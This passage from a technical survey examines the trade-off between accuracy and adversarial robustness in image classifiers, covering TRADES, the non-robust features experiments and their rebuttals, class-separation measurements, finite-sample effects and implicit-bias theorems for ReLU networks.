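A toy example shows how the terms can conflict. The numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, and neighboring stripes have different labels. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

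TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the identity, has one loss term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction from its prediction on the unaltered image, and lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term does not use the correct label. Ordinary adversarial training uses a single term for both accuracy and robustness.

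Each training step begins by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the image, because the second term is smallest at $x'=x$, where its gradient is zero and the attack could not start. PGD searches for the altered image that changes the prediction most, and the step then adjusts the weights to lower the weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues justify the two smooth terms by proving that, after a suitable transformation of the first, the terms bound how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error.

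The table shows how the weight $\beta$ affects a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a small convolutional network on MNIST with a budget of 0.1. The robust accuracies were measured with PGD, so they might be lower under AutoAttack.

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 boundary error | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
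| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the trade-off gets steadily worse as $\beta$ increases. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, robust accuracy rises by 4.6 points over the whole range of $\beta$, while clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point.

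A curve like this shows what one training method achieves, and another method may do better on the same data. On a larger network, TRADES with $\beta=1$ reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%. The older method had therefore not reached any limit set by the data. Raising $\beta$ can also lower both accuracies instead of trading one for the other, as it did for the smaller vision transformer in the previous section.

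The identity holds for every classifier, including one with both errors at zero, so it does not establish a conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten 1s and 3s, the network came close to zero on both. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 99.43%, so its natural and boundary errors added up to 0.57%. In the stripes example, accuracy and robustness conflict only because the stripes are so narrow that every input has neighbours with the other label within the attacker's reach. If classes of real images lie further apart than that, the example does not apply to them.

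### Fragile features in photographs

The case for a forced trade-off on photographs therefore needs evidence that photographs contain something like the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues found some indirect signs of this. When they plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss, the plots for adversarially trained networks followed edges and outlines, while those for ordinary networks looked like noise. Large attacks on the adversarially trained networks also produced pictures that people could take for another class.

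Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the idea directly. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled $\pm1$:

- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$.
- It is **robust** if some correlation survives the worst permitted change, so that $\mathbb E[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)]\ge\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$.
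- It is **non-robust** if it is useful but the attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

In the 900-feature example, each weak feature has a correlation of about 0.1, which the attack turns into −0.1.

Their main experiment trains a network on images whose visible content does not match their labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a cat, and choose another class, say deer.
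3. Use PGD to make a very small change, of Euclidean length at most 0.5, that leads the network to classify the cat as a deer.
4. Label the altered picture "deer", although people still see a cat.
5. Do the same for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new class is random in one version of the experiment and follows a fixed rule in the other, where every cat is relabeled as a deer and every deer as a dog. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned the visible content would classify real cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

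| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset, so what the new networks learned from the tiny changes must also occur in unaltered photographs of the same class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these changes contain non-robust features that predict labels.

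In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such features. They altered a random training image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a chosen photograph, then gave the altered image that photograph's label. A network trained on these images with standard training had 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy at that budget was 0.0% after standard training on the original photographs and 70.90% after adversarial training. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, clean accuracy was 87.68% and robust accuracy was 0.0%. Changing only the training data thus recovered some robustness, but less than a third of what adversarial training achieved.

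### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The small changes might also contain faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only these features got 23.5% of the real test set right, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his result with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.) Under the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is the stronger evidence.

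In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questions whether the altered pixels are needed. He trained a model on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it still classified the original test set better than chance. He regards the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as one case of a model learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the result but explain it by the same mechanism as their own. If a model labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second model can learn from that mistake that green suggests a frog. This would raise test accuracy only if green really did help to identify frogs.

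*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that not every attack uses predictive features. Nakkiran's attack searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still classify the image correctly. It fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. Networks trained on ordinary PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on the real test set, while networks trained on images from his attack reached only 2.5% and mostly learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

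Nakkiran also built a dataset with no weak features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had memorized 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Ordinary networks can therefore be fragile even when a robust classifier exists for the data. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features or to the dataset alone.

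Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are "useful". Like Ilyas and colleagues, they built one image set from the features of a robust network and one from those of an ordinary network. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same training method achieves on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that mainly help networks trained with labels.

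This finding changes the interpretation of non-robust features more than it changes the accuracy lost by removing them. The networks in the trade-off literature usually learn from labels, so they lose test accuracy when adversarial training removes a shortcut that raised it. The same study is stronger evidence against the claim that robust features suffice for robustness. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the least robust of the four kinds of network trained on the "robust" images kept only 0.23% accuracy.

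The cause of fragile features is also disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

### Whether photographs resemble the distribution

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents the result of Tsipras and colleagues as a statement that some distributions have a trade-off. That wording is appropriate because the trade-off in the theorem depends on $p$. If the strong feature always agreed with the label, $p$ would be 1 and a classifier could use that feature alone to reach 100% clean and robust accuracy. For photographs, the corresponding question is how often the features that survive an attack are enough to determine the label.

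The theorem also gives a lower bound on $p$, since a classifier with clean error $\delta$ and robust accuracy $r$ is possible only if $p/(1-p)\ge r/\delta$. The most accurate CIFAR-10 transformer in the previous section has 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255, which gives a ratio of 17.7 and a $p$ of at least 94.6%. Photographs in ten classes do not follow the theorem's two-class distribution, but if they did, some classifier would have about 94.6% on both measures, and the data could not explain why the best robust accuracy is still near 75%.

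Tsipras and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that people may well be both accurate and robust but score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people do not notice. Even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from such features and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using those features. The loss would then come from the limits of what current networks learn, and a better training method or a different architecture could reduce it.

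Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar position from their own theory. For two classes with normal distributions, they prove that adversarial training learns the correct class means but overestimates the variance in some directions, which makes the classifier less sensitive to useful but fragile features. In that model, robustness can reduce accuracy. They also describe very similar data on which standard training still produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Useful non-robust features can therefore make ordinary networks fragile even where robustness does not require any loss of accuracy.

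## The view that a classifier can be both accurate and robust

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets. They measure how far apart images of different classes are, and conclude that the accuracy lost in practice comes from current training methods.

### How far apart the classes are

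Yang and colleagues call a data distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. An attacker with a budget below $r$ then cannot turn inputs from two classes into the same image. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a 7 and a 1 are 0.8 apart if the pixel where they differ most has value 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

Yang and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The last column gives half the smaller of the training and test minimum distances, which is the largest $r$ for which the images are $r$-separated.

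| Dataset | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

On all four datasets, the budget is smaller than $r$, and on MNIST this would be true even at the more common budget of 0.3. The figures exclude a few bad images. In SVHN, for example, one picture appears twice with different labels, and Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images.

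### A classifier built from distances

Separation leads directly to a classifier. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that belong to class $i$. Give each class a score proportional to the distance from the input to that set, and predict the class with the lowest score:

$$f_i(x)=\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big),\qquad g(x)=\arg\min_i f_i(x).$$

If the distances measured on MNIST hold for all possible digits, the handwritten 7 is at distance 0 from the class of 7s and at least 0.737 from every other class. By the triangle inequality, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 changes each of these distances by at most 0.1. The altered image is therefore at most 0.1 from the 7s and at least 0.637 from any other digit, so the classifier still predicts 7. The same reasoning works for any budget below $r$, because the distance to the correct class stays below $r$ and the distance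 to every other class stays above it. Under this assumption, clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%.

The proof uses only two properties of the scores. On an unaltered input, the correct class's score is at least 2 higher than every other class's score. Near the data, the scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, so changing the input by $r$ moves each score by at most 1. A network with these two properties would be just as accurate and robust, without computing any distances.

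### How smooth trained networks are

Yang and colleagues then checked whether existing training methods produce networks that are smooth in this sense. For each test image they searched for the permitted change that moved the network's outputs most relative to its own size, and averaged the resulting ratios:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

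A low value means a smooth network. The comparison included two methods that encourage smoothness without training on attacked images. Gradient regularization penalizes a steep loss around each image, and locally linear regularization penalizes a curved one. These are the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack:

| Training method | Clean, test | Robust, test | Robust, training | Lipschitz estimate |
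|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44% | 22.05% | 26.55% | 94.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% | 13.1 |

The most robust networks are also among the smoothest, but smoothness alone does not explain their robustness. Gradient regularization gives almost the same Lipschitz estimate as TRADES with $\beta=1$ but only half the robust accuracy. The proof also requires the network to score the correct class clearly above the others, which the Lipschitz estimate does not measure.

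Around the images it has seen, the adversarially trained network comes fairly close to the classifier that the theorem guarantees. It correctly classifies 99.84% of unaltered training photographs and 93.45% of them under attack. On new photographs, its clean accuracy is 16 points lower and its robust accuracy is 50 points lower. A network trained in the standard way loses only 6 points of clean accuracy.

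Dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN it raised TRADES with $\beta=3$ from 91.85% to 94.10% clean accuracy and from 54.37% to 62.41% robust accuracy. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where TRADES with $\beta=6$ reached 84.69% clean accuracy, still nine points below standard training, and 52.32% robust accuracy. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, TRADES did not reduce clean accuracy. The larger of two networks reached 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% with standard training.

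### Separated classes and overlapping classes

This result is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because the two assume different data. In their example, the strong feature does not always match the label, and the weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any real value. Any combination of feature values can therefore occur with either label. Because the classes overlap, no positive $r$ separates them, and the distance-based classifier does not exist.

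Yang and colleagues argue that photographs are of the separated kind. They add that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the perturbation budget is at least $2\eta$, twice the shift of each weak feature, while real budgets are far below the measured separation. However, the separation is the distance between individual inputs, which is a different quantity from $\eta$, the average shift of a feature over a whole class.

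A finite sample can also look separated when the distribution is not. In the example with 900 weak features, $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, a distance of 0.4 between classes would be enough to pass the test. Two inputs with 900 random features almost always differ greatly in at least one of them, and a short calculation shows that in a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels is almost certain to be more than 3 apart. This sample would pass the test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though the trade-off is provable for its distribution.

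The measurements therefore show that some classifier is accurate and robust on the images already collected. Extending this result to new images requires assuming that the collected images represent everything the distribution can produce. Yang and colleagues state this assumption. They also argue that any confusing images must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

### How far robustness moves the decision boundary

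A result from October 2026 covers classes that do touch. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider two classes and place no limit on the complexity of the classifier: any region $A$ of the input space may be the region labelled 1. The Bayes classifier $A_0$ is the region where label 1 is the more probable one. The robust classifier $A_\varepsilon$ is the region with the lowest robust error at budget $\varepsilon$. Within any bounded part of the input space,

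$$d_{\mathcal H}(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\le\begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}&\text{if the boundary of }A_0\text{ may have corners,}\\[2pt] C_1\,\varepsilon&\text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_{\mathcal H}$ is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other. The constants depend on the data, the norm and the number of dimensions, but not on $\varepsilon$.

The theorem requires continuous densities, with inputs occurring everywhere in the space. The difference between the two densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Separated classes violate these conditions because they have an empty gap between them. So does the example of Tsipras and colleagues, whose strong feature takes only the values $-1$ and $+1$. (Morris and colleagues describe that example as a conflict for linear classifiers, but its theorem covers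 every classifier.)

The square root comes from corners. Suppose the Bayes region is the inside of a V in the plane. Inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary are open to attack, so a shorter boundary lowers the robust error. Rounding the tip of the V with a circle of radius $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which is worth about $\varepsilon r$. It also mislabels a small area of size $r^2$, in which the two densities differ by about $r$, at a cost of about $r^3$. The best radius balances the two:

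$$\varepsilon r\approx r^3\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r\approx\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

A smooth boundary has no tip to cut off, and its best shift is only of order $\varepsilon$.

These bounds measure geometric distance, not the clean accuracy a robust classifier loses. That loss depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries and how clear their labels are. In the V example, the extra clean error is of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, which is smaller than the shift. A thin layer can have a much larger effect in high dimensions. In a cube with side 1 and 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, nearly all of the volume lies within 0.031 of the surface.

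The constants matter for the same reason. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is close to 1 for any realistic image. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension $d$, but in the smooth case $C_1$ is proportional to $d$. With $d=3072$ and $\varepsilon=0.031$, the bound is about 95 times a constant that depends on the data. Unless that constant is around 0.01 or smaller, the bound allows a shift larger than the whole brightness range.

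The theorem also needs a rich class of classifiers. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks in which the trade-off appears only among simple classifiers. For linear classifiers on one such task,

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge1\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0,$$

so a linear classifier with almost no clean error fails under almost every attack. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off in practice may likewise come from the structure of current classifiers.

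The version of Morris and colleagues' theorem for finite training sets needs an enormous amount of data. For a boundary with corners, the number of samples must grow roughly like $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $d$ is the input dimension. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, a budget of 0.3 would require more than $10^{600}$ images.

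### How correct extra data can raise clean error

With few training examples, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when the learner can represent a perfect classifier. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a staircase-shaped function. The task is to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$, and the true function rounds $x$ to the nearest integer. Nearly all inputs are integers. The attacker may move an integer up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which never changes the correct answer because each step of the staircase is flat.

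An attack therefore does not change the true function's predictions, so the function is perfectly robust and its robust loss equals its clean loss. Any other function has a robust loss at least as large as its clean loss, and a clean loss at least as large as the true function's. With unlimited data, standard and adversarial training both produce the staircase.

Now suppose the training set contains only the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 1 and 2. The learner fits the smoothest curve through its training points.

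- **Standard training** fits a straight line. For the input 9 it predicts 9, which is correct, and it is correct on every other integer too. Only the rare inputs between integers give it small errors.
- **Adversarial training** also requires the value 2 at $2-\varepsilon$ and $2+\varepsilon$, and likewise around 0 and 1. The smoothest curve through these points has three flat steps and leaves the last one almost level. For the input 9 it predicts a value close to 2.

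Although all the added points have the right targets, the resulting curve is much less accurate on unaltered inputs. The flat steps are a true local feature of the function, but fitting them made the learner miss the overall slope, which matters more for the average test input.

In their simulations, Raghunathan and colleagues drew most inputs from the first five steps of the true function and added noise to the targets. With 40 samples, the robust curve extrapolated badly. The training problem is convex, so this failure cannot come from an optimizer getting stuck. With 25,000 samples, the training set covered all the steps, and the robust curve had a lower clean error than the standard one. Robust training also had a lower clean error when they made the true function flat everywhere, because requiring equal predictions around each point averaged out some of the noise.

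In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) work out exactly when correct extra data make linear regression less accurate. The target is $y=x^\top\theta^*$ without noise, and the learner picks the shortest vector $\theta$ that fits its data. Suppose $\theta^*=(1,0,2)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with target 2. The shortest solution is $(0,0,2)$, which is wrong only in the first coordinate.

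Next, we add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1. The first two coordinates of $\theta$ must now sum to 1, and the shortest way to do this is to split the value equally, giving $(0.5,0.5,2)$. This halves the error in the first coordinate, but the second coordinate, which was correct before, is now off by 0.5.

Whether this helps depends on how large each coordinate tends to be in test inputs. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squared values of the first two coordinates, and assume that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The clean error is $\lambda_1$ before the addition and $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$ after it. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=9$ it rises from 1 to 2.5. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ it falls from 1 to 0.5. For positive $\theta_1^*$ and nonnegative $\theta_2^*$, the error rises exactly when

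$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*).$$

In the general theorem, the extra data reduce clean error by $v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v$, where $v$ is the part of $\theta^*$ that the extra data reveal, $w$ is the part that remains unknown, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of the input coordinates. The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The second can be negative, because a learner biased toward short solutions may fit the new information by introducing errors in directions that remain unknown. In the example with $\lambda_2=9$, the terms are 2.5 and −4, so the error grows by 1.5.

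The harm disappears when the data determine every coordinate of $\theta^*$. Adding the input $(1,0,0)$ with its target, 1, would give the learner $\theta^*$ exactly and reduce the clean error to zero. Extra data also do no harm when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, because the clean error then weights all coordinates equally, as does the norm that the learner minimizes.

The extra input here has a correct target, but it is not a small change to the original input, so the staircase is the closer analogy to an attack. Both examples predict a number instead of a class, and neither involves a neural network. Some evidence from networks supports the same conclusion. In the 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training images, but only 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy on the test images. Standard training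 gave 95.2% clean test accuracy. The adversarially trained network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, and its clean accuracy fell only on images it had not seen.

On MNIST, adversarial training at a budget of 0.3 gave a lower clean error than standard training. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a small drop in clean accuracy on this dataset, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to an initialization that kept adversarial training from converging. If the finite-sample explanation is right, the drop on photographs should shrink with more training data, and robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images, should also reduce it.

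### Whether such a classifier can be learned

The main objection to the argument from separation is that an accurate and robust classifier can exist without anyone being able to find it. The distance-based classifier needs every input in each class, but a learner has only a sample, and the nearest image in that sample to a new photograph of a cat may well show a truck.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to the class of a photograph, as a check by Yang and colleagues shows. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the separation again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice what a budget of 0.031 requires. A dataset can therefore pass the separation test even if its labels carry no information. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with real labels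 and 0.476 with random ones. If images of the same class were usually closer together than images of different classes, this average should have been much larger with real labels.

Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks with access to the test images to show that such networks can at least represent an accurate and robust classifier. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy, and on SVHN 100.00% and 99.90%. These results show that the networks are large enough to be both accurate and robust on these particular images. They do not show that the networks could be both on the whole distribution, or that training could achieve this without the test images.

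For a whole distribution, the required network may be very large. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, answer Yang and colleagues directly with a construction in which the classes are separated and a flat plane divides them perfectly:

1. Divide each of the first $d-1$ coordinates into $K$ positions, and place one input at each of the $K^{d-1}$ grid points.
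2. Give each input a label, in any pattern.
3. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for label $+1$ and slightly below ½ for label $-1$.

Without an attack, the last coordinate determines the label. An attacker can set that coordinate to exactly ½ for every input, which removes the information, so a robust classifier has to store the label of each grid point separately. With 784 coordinates and ten positions along each one except the last, there are $10^{783}$ grid points. Li and colleagues prove that for some patterns of labels, any network whose size is not exponential in $d$ has a robust error above a fixed constant. Fitting a finite training set takes far fewer parameters. About $Nd$, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify $N$ separated inputs robustly when the budget is less than half of $r$.

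This bound is for the worst case, and the labels of real images do not form an arbitrary pattern on a grid. Images also vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Li and colleagues cite work that compresses MNIST digits to about ten numbers each. For data with $k$ intrinsic dimensions, they prove that the necessary network size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, again in the worst case. A network of that size could be practical for digits, but probably not for photographs if their intrinsic dimension is much higher.

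The budget's size relative to the separation also matters. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how many parameters a network needs to fit training data robustly, as a function of the ratio $\varepsilon/r$. When the ratio is tiny, robust memorization needs almost no more parameters than ordinary memorization. When it exceeds ½ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, some datasets need a first hidden layer as wide as the input, provided there are more training examples than input dimensions. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured give a ratio of about 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 for SVHN.

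The number of training examples needed also depends on the margin. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) examines tasks that some linear classifier solves with perfect accuracy and robustness. When the classes are only just far enough apart for the budget, there are tasks on which every learning method has an expected robust error of at least order $d/n$ after $n$ examples, while the clean error of a standard method falls like $1/n$. The robust learner then needs about $d$ times as many examples to reach the same error. When the classes are clearly further apart than the budget requires, this extra factor of $d$ disappears. The measured distances would put CIFAR-10 in this easier case, but no linear classifier of raw pixels separates its classes.

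A robust classifier may be too hard to compute even when there are enough examples to determine it. Nakkiran describes earlier work showing that, under reasonable assumptions, a number of examples polynomial in the size of the problem is often enough to determine a robust classifier if one exists. That work also includes an artificial task for which no algorithm can find such a classifier in polynomial time, assuming standard cryptography is secure.

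## The view that ordinary training selects fragile networks

Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists and the data are plentiful. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training set perfectly, and the training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution over the others is called its implicit bias. Researchers study this bias mainly to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still classify new inputs well, as Vardi (2022) describes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Several theorems show that the same bias can also lead to fragile networks.

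### Small weights instead of distant boundaries

The simplest case is a linear classifier on two classes that infinitely many planes can separate. Most theorems are about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual logistic loss, gradient flow converges to the plane with the largest margin, the one furthest from the nearest training inputs. That plane also withstands the largest Euclidean perturbations of those inputs, so in this case the bias of training favours robustness.

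The theorems on networks concern two layers of the form

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x+b_j),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and the sign of the output is the predicted label. Once the training loss is small enough, gradient flow on such a network moves towards a solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training input.}$$

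More exactly, the weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution (a KKT point) but may not be optimal. This optimization problem favors small weights, and a network with small weights can have a decision boundary very close to the data.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example that shows the difference. It has 784 inputs with 784 coordinates each. Input $i$ has the value 28 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The first 392 inputs have label $+1$ and the others $-1$. Both networks below have one neuron per input, with $v_j=y_j$, and output the exact label for every input.

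| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_j$ | $2x_j/784$ | $x_j/784$ |
| Bias $b_j$ | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| Euclidean change that reverses a prediction | more than 14 | 2.83 |

In the network with biases, an input activates its own neuron and leaves all the others at −1, so a small change cannot activate them. Without biases, the other neurons are exactly at zero. An attacker who adds 1/7 to each of the last 392 positions activates all the negative neurons at once. Each contributes very little, but together they lower the output from $+1$ to $-1$. The network without biases does better on the minimization problem because its weights are smaller.

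### Theorems for two-layer ReLU networks

Vardi and colleagues prove that the example reflects a general pattern. They take $n$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions and assume that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, which limits $n$ to about $d/3$ at most. A sufficiently wide network exists that fits these inputs and withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order. Yet every network that gradient flow can converge to fails on every training input after a change of length

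$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 n}}\right),$$

where $c$ is the share of the rarer label. With balanced labels and a number of inputs proportional to $d$, a change of constant length is enough, however large $d$ becomes.

The attack is the same for all inputs, apart from its sign. It shifts each input along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the positive training inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. At a KKT point each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs, so a move in this direction affects all the neurons together. The attack also depends only on the training data, so it works against every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width or initialization. This matches the behavior of real networks, where a single change can often fool a network on many images and an attack made for one network often fools another.

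The theorem covers only training inputs and requires fewer of them than there are dimensions. In experiments on random synthetic data, Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ inputs. A change much shorter than $\sqrt d$ in the same direction still flipped the network's classification of at least 92% of them.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove both restrictions by assuming clusters. Their data come from $k$ normal distributions, each with its own label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and the training set needs only about $k$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. They prove three things:

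- Gradient flow, once its training loss is low enough, converges to a network that classifies new inputs almost perfectly.
- A change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses nearly all of that network's predictions on new inputs, if each label has a fixed share of the clusters.
- Another two-layer network is just as accurate and withstands any change up to $\sqrt d/8$.

The robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps it inactive on inputs from the other clusters. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is accurate and withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. These data therefore satisfy the separation condition of Yang and colleagues, and a simple learner can exploit that separation, but gradient flow on a network still does not find the robust solution.

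### Feature averaging, with four clusters

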